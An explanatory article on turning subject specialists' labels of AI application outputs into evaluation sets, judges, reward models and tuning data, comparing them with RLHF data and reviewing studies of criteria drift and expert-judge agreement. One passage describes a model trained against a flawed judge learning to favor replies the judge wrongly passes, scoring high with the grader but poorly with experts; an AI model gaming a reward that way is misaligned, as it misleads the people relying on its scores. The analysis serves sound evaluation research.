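# Expert Feedback on Generative AI Applications as a Training Signal for Judges, Reward Models and Tuned Models

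## Expert labels on an application and preference data for training

Expert feedback on a generative AI application consists of subject specialists' judgements about the text it produces. Such an application, for example a support chatbot or a tool that summarizes contracts, passes a user's request to a large language model and returns what the model writes. Conventional software tests work poorly on this text because most requests have many acceptable answers and a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. So the teams that build these applications ask specialists to review stored outputs, mark each one good or bad, give a reason, and write what the answer should have been. Judgements in this structured form are expert labels.

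Teams collect expert labels mainly to find out how well an application works, but they can also use them to build a judge, which is a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. They can fit a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score outputs, and then train a model to produce outputs that score higher. Or they can tune the language model that writes the answers directly on the labels. These uses resemble reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that helped turn language models from text predictors into assistants. But a few hundred expert labels differ from RLHF data in several respects besides scale, and the differences affect how well a signal drawn from one application's labels can represent quality in general.

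### A billing assistant and its 200 traces

Suppose a software company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their bills. The company keeps a trace of every exchange. Microsoft's *Collect feedback and expectations by labeling existing traces* describes a trace as holding the input, the output and the steps in between, including any documents the application retrieved and any tools it called. The company gives 200 of these traces to two billing specialists. Each specialist marks every answer pass or fail with a reason, and writes a corrected answer for every failure.

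In one of the traces, a customer who switched from a monthly to an annual plan in mid-March asks why the card shows two charges. The assistant looks up the account, retrieves a help article on duplicate payments, apologizes, and promises to refund the second charge within ten days. The reply is polite and clear but wrong, because the second charge is the annual fee, less a credit for the unused half of March, and the company owes no refund. Both specialists mark the reply as a failure, note that it treats an upgrade charge as a duplicate, and write a version that explains the two charges. Someone who saw only the question and the reply could not have caught the mistake, because the evidence is in the account record in the trace.

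Microsoft's guide covers MLflow, an open-source toolkit for building and testing AI applications, whose terms are convenient for describing the rest of the process. A labeling schema is a question that reviewers answer about each trace. It sets the question's wording, the answer format (such as a menu or a text box), the limits on the answer, and any instructions, according to *Create and manage labeling schemas* from Databricks, which sells a hosted version of MLflow. The billing company needs one schema for a pass/fail question with room for a comment, and another for a text box where reviewers enter the corrected answer. A labeling session combines a set of traces, the schemas, and the experts who will review the traces. Databricks' *Create and manage labeling sessions* advises 25 to 100 traces per session to keep reviewers from tiring, so the 200 billing traces would need at least two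 sessions.

For new projects, Databricks now recommends review queues, which combine the questions and the assignment of reviewers in one place, as its *Collect structured human feedback with review queues* explains. In the open-source version, the first reviewer to complete a trace in a shared queue clears it for everyone, according to MLflow's *Review Queues*. A company that wants verdicts from both of its specialists on all 200 traces therefore has to send the traces to each specialist's personal queue. Otherwise it gets only one verdict per trace and can't tell where the two would have disagreed.

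MLflow stores an expert's pass/fail mark and corrected answer as different types of record. The mark is feedback, meaning a judgement on an output, and the corrected answer is an expectation, meaning a statement of what the output should have been. In MLflow's *Feedback Concepts*, a feedback record has a name, a value, a rationale and a source. The source may be a person, a judge or a piece of code, so a specialist's "fail" and a judge's "fail" are stored in the same format. Expectations always come from human experts, according to MLflow's *Expectation Concepts*.

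The more useful difference is that feedback applies to one particular answer, while an expectation applies to the input and, as Databricks puts it, is always the same for that input. If the company replaces its language model next month, the new assistant will write a different reply about the two charges. The old "fail" will not apply to that reply, but the corrected answer can still be compared with it.

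The distinction Databricks draws between subjective feedback and objective ground-truth expectations does not always hold in billing work. The verdict on the two charges is highly objective, but a corrected answer is one of many good replies, and specialists sometimes disagree about what a good reply is. For example, if a customer asks for a refund on day 31 when the policy allows 30 days, one specialist would refuse, while the other has always approved such requests. Each record in a Databricks evaluation dataset holds a single ground-truth value per field, and when a team copies labels from a session, a new expectation overwrites an existing one with the same name. If the two specialists work in separate sessions, the labels copied last become the ground truth, and the dataset no longer shows the disagreement.

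### How RLHF uses human preferences

Researchers first developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train models that summarize text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to the full range of requests people were sending to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They called the result InstructGPT, and their contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 even when the InstructGPT model was a hundred times smaller. The procedure has three steps.

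1. **Supervised tuning.** Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts here.
2. **Fitting a reward model.** The tuned model produces between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them. Each ranking breaks up into preference pairs, that is, two answers to one prompt with a mark for the one the person preferred. Four answers give six pairs and nine give thirty-six. A separate model then learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number.
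3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model in training, which the field calls the policy, answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the policy drifts away from the model that came out of supervised tuning. Without it, the policy would be freer to move toward strange text that the reward model happens to score well.

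In the last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the contractors, which makes the method affordable. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank answers to about 33,000 training prompts, and the reward model then scored 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning. Lambert explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, why people contribute preferences. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so preferences serve as a measurable proxy for the quality people want. It is also much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

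### Point by point

The billing company's labels and the InstructGPT preference data differ on nearly every count.

| | Billing labels | Preference data of Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels | Two billing specialists | About 40 contractors, after a screening test |
| Whose outputs | The deployed assistant's | Mostly the supervised model's, some from later policies |
| Which inputs | Customers' billing questions | Prompts of many kinds, mostly from OpenAI's Playground, a page for trying out models |
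| Unit judged | One answer, against the company's rules | Four to nine answers to one prompt, against each other |
| Volume | 200 traces, 400 verdicts | About 33,000 training prompts, with 6 to 36 possible pairs each |
| Instructions | A short question, plus what the specialists already know | A detailed guide to helpful, truthful and harmless answers |
| Purpose | Finding this assistant's failures | Training a general assistant |

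Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors who agreed with the researchers' own rankings and were good at spotting sensitive content. They did not select for knowledge of a particular subject, and the contractors generally skipped items that called for expertise they lacked. Because the contractors had not written the prompts, they had to infer what the user wanted, and they could not see the setting in which anyone would read the answer. A contractor in that position, shown the assistant's warm apology about the two charges next to a curt but correct explanation, might well have ranked the apology first.

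The specialists' labels are therefore more useful on billing questions, but RLHF data also reflects the preferences of particular people. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list three groups that influenced their data: the contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time; the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room; and OpenAI's customers, who supplied the prompts. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Their data reflects a small group's judgments on a wide range of requests. The billing specialists are an even smaller group and label only a narrow range of requests, but they know the subject.

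The source of the labeled outputs matters more for training than for evaluation. Lambert stresses the value of on-policy data, which means feedback on outputs of the model being trained, or at least of its close relatives. Models write differently, so feedback on one model's outputs transfers imperfectly to another. The billing traces record a whole application, which combines a language model, quite possibly another company's, with a prompt, a search function and an account lookup. If the billing company tunes its own small model, none of the 200 labels will concern text that the small model wrote. Some failures also originate outside the language model. In the two-charges trace, the search function returned the wrong help article, and tuning the model would not fix the search. MLflow lets a reviewer attach a label to a single step within a trace, which would help a team separate these cases,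 provided the specialists can tell which step went wrong.

The inputs differ in breadth and in how people chose them. To keep theirs varied, Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, allowed at most 200 prompts per user, and put no user's prompts in both the training and test data. They took prompts from the Playground and left out those from customers' finished products, partly because consent was easier to get in the Playground, so even this broad collection lacks prompts from applications like the billing assistant. Traces for expert review usually come from a more targeted search. Microsoft's guide suggests borderline answers, edge cases that automated judges do not cover, and cases where automated scores look wrong, along with some representative samples. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it means that the share of the 200 traces that pass does not estimate the share of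 customers who get a good answer, and that a model tuned on those traces would be trained on rare problems as if they were common.

A preference label compares answers, whereas a pass/fail label judges a single answer against a standard. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that a model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Pass/fail labels leave two passing answers unranked, and since each trace usually records a different question, the team cannot simply pair a pass from one trace with a fail from another. A failed answer and its correction do make a pair, although a person, rather than the policy, wrote the better answer. The difference between the two kinds of label is also less sharp in practice than in the table. Before ranking the InstructGPT answers, the contractors rated each one from 1 to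 7 and answered a series of yes/no questions about it, including whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Those ratings look much like application labels, but the reward model learned from the rankings.

The billing company has far less data than a typical preference dataset, and the data cost far less. Lambert describes a preference data contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one. But the billing company gets a second opinion on every item, while Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases, because of cost. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to tuning models on narrow tasks, recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, so 200 billing traces may be enough to start tuning, though they can't cover a broad range of cases.

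The InstructGPT researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations. Contractors could therefore have ranked the same two answers differently under the two sets of instructions. The billing specialists have a single line of instructions on a screen, and most of their standard comes from policy manuals and their own experience, so their written reasons are valuable for identifying which rule an answer broke when the label is only "fail".

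### From labels to uses

Collecting these labels does not train any model. When a specialist clicks "fail", MLflow records the verdict on the trace or, in a labeling session, on a copy of the trace. The language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, do not change, so the next customer with two charges may get the same false promise of a refund. MLflow's page on review queues lists three next steps for a team with finished reviews: evaluate the application, align a judge, and build an evaluation dataset. The list does not include training the application's model, but Kafrouni's *Review Queues*, a post on MLflow's site, mentions that a team could later use its record of successes and failures to retrain agents.

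The most direct use of the specialists' answers is as an evaluation set. The company runs each new version of the assistant on the same questions and compares its replies with those answers. Databricks' *10-minute demo* shows this process for one trace. A user's thumbs-down flags a reply, an expert checks it and writes the ideal response, and an automated scorer compares the application's output with the expert's response. The billing company's specialists write corrected answers only for failures, so it has no reference answers for the questions the assistant got right unless it adopts the passing replies as references.

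The specialists' reasons help the team building a judge define what counts as a failure, and their verdicts let the team check whether the judge's grades match their own. Adjusting the judge to improve that match is called judge alignment. A judge that agrees with the specialists well enough can then grade the thousands of traces they do not have time to read.

The company can use the labels to tune the assistant itself. The model can learn to imitate the corrected answers, as in the supervised step of RLHF, learn from pairs of failed and corrected answers, or train against a score derived from the verdicts. The company should not test the tuned model on the traces it used for tuning, because a good result might only show that the model had memorized the corrections. With 200 traces, each one used for training noticeably shrinks the evaluation set.

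### Judges and reward models

A judge and a reward model both grade outputs that a person would otherwise have to grade. A judge is usually a general-purpose language model with a written instruction, perhaps with some graded examples, and a team can change its behavior by editing the text. It can return a verdict and a reason. A reward model gets its behavior from training. To build one, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the final layer of a language model, which turns its internal state into words, with a layer that outputs a single number.

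That score has no natural zero, because training fixes only how far one answer to a prompt should score above another. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to shift the scale until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. Such a reward model can place the apology about the two charges below a correct explanation, but it cannot determine by itself that the apology fails. When the billing company monitors its assistant, it wants to know whether an answer fails, and a pass/fail judge is meant to determine that.

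A judge's grade can serve as the reward in training, although judges usually measure finished systems and reward models usually drive training. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning uses the same graders as its evaluation tools, and a grader can be a language model with a prompt. For each training question, the system samples several answers, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the model's weights toward the answers with higher scores. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also lets customers select "Model as judge" as the reward function and train directly on stored logs of an application's calls to a model. A ModelScope guide gives an example very close to the billing assistant, in which automated grades of a chatbot's answers to refund questions become rewards. OpenAI is leaving this business. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation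 platform, and existing customers can start fine-tuning jobs only through January 6, 2027, according to a notice that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

When a company uses a judge only for monitoring, a few wrongly passed replies make its quality figures slightly too high. When the same judge supplies the reward, training favors replies that the judge wrongly passes. OpenAI's *Graders* describes the symptom as a model that scores high with the grader but poorly with human experts.

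Disagreement among the experts also becomes more harmful. OpenAI's guide tells teams to check, before any such training, that qualified experts reach the same answers independently. The two billing specialists disagree about the refund on day 31. A judge built to follow the one who refuses would reward refusals, and the tuned assistant would tend to refuse refunds on day 31, even though nobody at the company had decided that it should.

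## Field studies of how teams produce expert labels

Researchers who have watched or interviewed teams producing expert labels report that graders often work out their standard while they grade, and that the person giving the verdict is sometimes a developer guessing what the expert would say. A team that trains a judge or a model on such labels, however, assumes that the specialists knew what they wanted before they began and applied the same standard to every trace.

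For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on existing language models in fields including health care, law and education. Fifteen of them repeatedly consulted domain experts during development. Lawyers checked legal accuracy, and interior designers scored the output of a retail product. Teams drew their criteria from user sessions, experts' comments and the developers' own reactions to outputs. One practitioner admitted that they did not know what good looked like before release. Another practitioner's team settled on "groundedness", meaning that the customer's documents support the answer, because colleagues objected to it least.

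### Grading in EvalGen

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, looked closely at the grading itself. They built EvalGen, an add-on to the prompt-testing tool ChainForge that turns a person's grades into automatic checks. Each check, or assertion, passes or fails an output. It is either a short Python function, which suits a word limit, or a prompt to a judge, which suits something like tone. A session goes like this:

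1. The user chooses whether to have a language model suggest criteria, to write them by hand, or to grade at least five outputs first.
2. The user edits the list of criteria and decides whether code or a judge should check each one.
3. GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs.
4. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that the candidate assertions suggest are bad and outputs that look fine.
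5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades. A report card then shows the set's coverage, which is the share of bad outputs that at least one assertion fails, and its false failure rate, which is the share of good outputs that at least one assertion fails.

With coverage C and false failure rate F, the researchers define alignment as the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F:

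alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

The researchers tested EvalGen on 100 product descriptions, giving it their grades for 16 of them. The assertions it chose caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also failed 39% of the good ones, for an alignment of 66%.

They then watched nine people use the tool for up to 40 minutes each. All nine had built language-model products at work. They checked a model's attempts to pick out and describe up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Only two chose to grade before looking at criteria. One of the other seven later regretted not doing so and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

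Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but settle their criteria by grading. One participant twice reported failing an output only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those two labels misreport what the participant thought. At the end, participants' ratings of whether the assertions matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The researchers attributed the low scores mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

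### The missing apology

Suppose one of the billing specialists works through the 200 traces in order, and for the first 60 checks only whether the assistant explained the charge correctly. Ten of those answers correct a mistake by the company without apologizing, and the specialist passes them all. In trace 61, a customer writes in for the third time because the company billed them twice for a canceled plan. The assistant refunds the money and says nothing else. The specialist finds this cold, marks it as a failure with the reason "no apology", and from then on fails every similar answer, 16 in all.

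Later the specialist reaches the trace about the switch to an annual plan, in which the assistant apologized for a correct charge. The specialist now has to narrow the new criterion from "apologize" to "apologize when the company was at fault". The standard has drifted in both of the ways that Shankar and colleagues observed, even though the specialist was never careless.

### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

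EvalGen's users were developers grading a task they had just seen. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a team that had domain experts to consult. From June to August 2025, the first author spent 12 weeks as a member of a three-person development team at a private US university, observing for 70.8 hours and interviewing developers and experts. The team was building a chatbot to answer instructors' questions about teaching. The experts worked at or with the university's teaching center, whose consultants advise faculty on the same questions.

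The developers first went to the experts for sample conversations. They hoped to record real consultations but gave up the idea because recording required consent and might have made faculty less open. They then staged a few conversations with four participants, which produced too little material and messy transcripts. Next they built a simulator, a chatbot that played an instructor with a problem, and paid 18 experts by the hour to answer it in writing. This produced over 130 dialogues, which the team considered too few and too similar for tuning a model. The developers used them as patterns for 1,000 synthetic dialogues and, for lack of time, trained on those without reviewing them first.

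The developers consulted experts again about evaluation criteria. They had drafted a list from online advice about good teaching consultations and found it too generic. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with a judge's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves. When the experts disagreed with the judge, they tried to clarify the criteria's wording. But they could not immediately see how new wording changed the scores, and their edits stayed small. Some also had trouble remembering that they were there to assess the criteria rather than the chatbot.

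Last, the team asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers against the criteria. The experts soon found this too tedious, because they had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and justify each rating. The developers took over the grading, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, which by then were partly their own. A team that inherits grades like these has to find out whose judgement they represent, since MLflow's source field would name only the developer who entered them.

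### Reusing labels made this way

The billing file now holds ten passes and 16 failures for the same kind of answer. A reward model fitted to these labels would learn that an answer without an apology has about a 38% chance of passing, which was never the specialist's view. A judge that applied the specialist's final standard perfectly would still be marked wrong on ten traces. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, called this problem concept evolution and warned that the resulting inconsistent labels can harm a trained system. *Machine Teaching* (2017) gives the example of someone who labels botanical garden websites as pages about gardening, then decides that they are not and has to relabel all the earlier ones.

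Criteria formed on one model's outputs may also miss the faults of the next model. Shankar and colleagues argue that any change to the prompt or the model can cause new drift, although they did not test this. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) offers some support. In that study, five dietitians, five math teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria for a task, first from the prompt alone and again after reading three model answers. The criteria they added after reading tended to follow what was in the answers, so a fault absent from all three was less likely to prompt a criterion.

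When nearly every output scored perfectly on a criterion, the university developers took this as a sign that the criterion might not matter and tried another that separated the two models they were comparing. That is reasonable for choosing between two models, but a third might fail on the criterion they set aside. Similarly, if the current billing assistant never reveals one customer's details to another, nothing will prompt the specialists to write a criterion about it, and their 200 labels will contain no such failures for a judge to learn from.

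The choice of traces has a similar effect, and the right choice depends on how the labels will be used. Shankar and colleagues compared ways of picking 16 outputs to grade. Random picks gave assertion sets whose alignment with the full set of grades varied widely between trials, while picks guided by how suspicious an output looked did better. *Metric Match* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of human labels to estimate how well a judge agrees with people. It draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. This cut the estimation error by 18.7% on average compared with a single random subset, though it had the lower error in only 53.8% of trials. A plain random sample is still safer for estimating the share of customers who get a good answer.

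The choice of experts matters at least as much. In Szymanski and colleagues' study of dietitians and teachers, the professionals wrote criteria about facts and long-term benefit, while the lay users cared more about layout and plain language. Asked about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar, and a lay user wanted every ingredient listed. Billing specialists may likewise approve a correct explanation that most customers can't follow. The pool is also limited to experts who agree to take part. The university experts told Szymanski's team that they trusted the project because their colleagues ran it, and that they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial one.

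### The cost of expert time

Three of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed complained that specialists are expensive to recruit, but few sources give a price. For medical text, Unell and colleagues assume five minutes per label at $500 an hour, the top of the range they quote for oncologists, which comes to about $42 a label. On these assumptions, their method saves $1,041.67 in one case because it needs only 25 labels to match random selection with 50. At the same pace, the billing company's 400 verdicts would take about 33 hours, not counting time spent writing corrections. They would cost about $16,700 at the oncologist's rate and far less at a billing specialist's.

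Experts' patience limits how much they can label, as does the budget. One of the university's experts could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a sitting, or 15 to 20 minutes of work, before the problems began to repeat. Relabeling after every change of criteria means more of this work for people who already find it tiring.

### How much the field studies can show

Small qualitative studies are good at showing how something happens, but they cannot show how common it is. Shankar and colleagues could watch a person change a grade and hear the reason, which a finished file of labels would not reveal. But their count of five out of nine participants cannot establish a rate, especially since the nine had answered a Twitter post about this problem. The ethnography covers one team at one university and ends before the chatbot's release. Its observer had studied expert involvement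 before and took part in the team's meetings. *RubricCraft* (2026) and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) both cite Shankar and colleagues on criteria drift, but these citations add no new observations.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and one unchanged idea appeared in both. Ratings of that idea were only moderately repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. Yet the weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other listed qualities did not change detectably. This suggests that much of the variation in expert labels may come from unsteady scoring rather than changing criteria,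 at least when someone else has supplied the criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned an automated evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44, so there was no gain after they corrected for the shift. The corrected estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real improvement of nearly half a point. Even so, a billing company that sees its pass rate rise after an update should check whether its specialists have become more lenient. Repeating a few old traces in each session would help.

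### Would written guidelines be enough?

These findings may only show what happens when people grade without proper instructions. The participants in the EvalGen study had only a prompt to work from. Professionals often know their standards in advance. The dietitians, for example, wrote exact limits for sugar, fiber and protein before seeing any answers. A billing company already has a refund policy, and its style guide could easily have included a rule about apologies.

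The written prompt in EvalGen told the model not to extract hashtags as entities. One participant took this to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike", and another that it should list Nike without the hash sign. Both readings are reasonable, and people noticed the ambiguity only when they saw outputs that raised it. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue that complete guidelines are often prohibitively hard to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that screening out poor workers does not help when the guidelines are the problem. The researchers in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored eight fixed dimensions, but their ratings still drifted.

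The best defense of guidelines is that specialists can write them after grading a pilot batch, revising their criteria as they go. They then grade everything, including the pilot, under the final version. This seems right for a training set, since the labels need to follow one standard, but it means paying for some traces twice, and a new model may require further revisions. *Machine Teaching* suggests labeling the parts of a concept separately, which saves some of the regrading. If the billing specialists record whether each answer apologized and whether the company was at fault, and later change their minds about apologies, the company can recompute the verdicts from those records. If the specialists find a problem that nobody recorded, someone still has to reread the traces.

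## Agreement studies: experts with each other and judges with experts

Two specialists who work from the same finished guidelines will still grade some traces differently. How often they differ affects both the quality of the labels and how well a team can test a judge, because the only test is to compare the judge's grades with theirs. In most published comparisons, judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This is a modest standard, since experts disagree a good deal, and judges meet it most reliably where experts have already written out what to check.

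### Cohen's kappa

Suppose each of the two billing specialists passes 160 of the 200 traces, and they give the same verdict on 168 of them, or 84%. Two people who handed out passes at random, at the same rate, would also agree quite often. They would both pass a trace 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from that level toward perfect agreement:

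kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the specialists, this is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0. The counts behind the figure are more informative than the figure itself:

| | Second specialist passes | Second specialist fails |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist passes | 144 | 16 |
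| First specialist fails | 16 | 24 |

The second specialist passes 16 of the 40 traces that the first fails. The two agree well on which replies are fine but much less well on which are failures, and the company is reviewing traces to find failures.

Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts. If each specialist had passed half the traces, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68, so kappas from tasks with different pass rates are hard to compare. Medical studies often report macro F1 instead. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of items on which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. For the billing specialists, that is 288/320 = 0.9 for passes and 48/80 = 0.6 for failures. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.75, so rare failures count as much as common passes. Random marking at the same rates would score about 0.5.

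### How disagreement between experts limits a judge

On each of the 32 disputed traces, a judge can match only one of the two specialists, so its agreement averaged over both cannot exceed 184 of the 200 traces, or 92%, however good the judge is. The company also cannot tell from these labels whether the judge sided with the right specialist on any disputed trace.

That limit is higher than the 84% agreement between specialists, which people often treat as the ceiling. Each specialist makes occasional slips, and a judge without slips would agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, two physicians marked the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6% (kappa 0.512, macro F1 0.756). The adjudicated labels matched one physician at 0.858 and the other at 0.898. A judge that reproduced those labels exactly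 would therefore score well above a second physician. A judge that agrees with experts only as often as they agree with each other is probably about as error-prone as another expert.

Researchers turn expert agreement into a pass mark for judges in different ways. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded answers to 159 items. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth to settle differences. They would accept the automated grader if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with a small test set, because less data makes the interval wider. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares a group of 90 physicians, mostly residents, with a group of 45, mostly more senior,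 over 82,500 matched decisions. It uses the agreement between the groups as the reference point for its judge. Because the groups are large, one unusually strict physician has little effect on the standard.

### Law and finance

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked 182 professionals in law and finance to write 1,100 realistic tasks. For each task, an expert wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria, each describing a strength or a fault in an answer. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and several language models mark each criterion as present or absent in answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks.

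| Grader | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on F1, so they seem to be about even with the experts. The researchers chose o4-mini because it cost less to run. Claude Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse, which is a reason to test the specific model that will be used as the judge.

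Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to cover a single point, contain everything a grader needs, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on the verdict, which made the judges' task easier. Experts had already done the difficult part by deciding what a sound answer to, say, a tax question has to mention, so judges only had to check whether the text mentioned it. Even so, two qualified people reached a kappa of only 0.589. Agreement between experts was 93.9% in a separate check, but there an independent expert assessed whether each criterion belonged in the rubric and did not grade any answers.

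The billing specialists' pass/fail question is broader than any of these criteria. A judge could agree with them on "the reply says the company owes no refund" and still differ on whether the whole reply should pass.

### Medicine

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes a much larger collection of repeated judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. The collection contains 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Usually two physicians graded each case, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, chance would produce about 65% agreement, and the kappa works out to roughly 0.37. HealthBench's developers found that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the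 type of criterion, and that agreement between the model grader and physicians fell in the same range. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 as the grader.

Replacing the strict and lenient graders in HealthBench would barely reduce disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks and the criterion's identity for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% to the individual case and noise. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 of a percentage point. They also tried to predict from the text which cases the physicians would disagree on, and did little better than guessing.

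The study found that physicians rarely disagreed on plainly good answers and often disagreed on borderline ones. The disagreement rate was 1.9% for answers that nearly everyone passed and 38.5% for answers that fewer than half passed. Part of this difference arises because the same votes define both quality and disagreement, but the pattern remained when the analysis excluded the case's own votes. Experts therefore agree least on the borderline traces that application teams tend to pick for review, which makes those traces poorly suited to measuring a judge.

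The odds of disagreement were also about two and a half times higher when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Two billing specialists who can see the account record should therefore disagree on fewer traces than two who see only the conversation. The reduction would be modest, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

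Judges do not always match the level of agreement among physicians on this material. *JHealthBench-L* also tested English-language graders on 52 cases from HealthBench's collection. The graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, compared with 0.728 for agreement between physicians.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Raw agreement between judges and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 (median 0.83) in the 13 studies for which the review compares it, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 (median 0.78) in the ten for which it compares kappa. These values are higher than those in HealthBench and PRBench, but they come from a small part of the literature and from very different tasks. Judges did well at checking short factual statements in hospital summaries (0.89 over 13,290 statements) and worse at grading mental health counseling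 (0.73). The most common judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the findings apply more to judges of the recent past than to the best available now.

A judge's measured agreement with experts can depend heavily on the reference used. In one of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, the same verdicts from a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Any report of an agreement figure therefore needs to specify whom the judge agreed with.

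### A failed exam with a score of 88

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gap in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. They gave three language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment in an invented case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o each graded the three drafts. GPT-4o was given the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

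| Author of the draft | Committee | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish open model | 8 | 85 |

The scores are out of 100 and the pass mark is 50. The committee and the judge gave fairly close grades for style and language: the committee gave the better two drafts 7 points out of 10, and the judge gave them 8. They disagreed on the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every draft zero and the judge gave every draft 28. The committee had found irrelevant and nonexistent provisions in the drafts. It also said that GPT-4.1's text looked like a real ruling until one read it carefully.

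Three drafts are far too few to estimate an error rate, and GPT-4o is an old model by now. The committee also knew that AI had written the drafts, which may have made it harsher, but that would hardly explain why the judge scored the weakest draft within five points of the best when the committee scored them 29 points apart.

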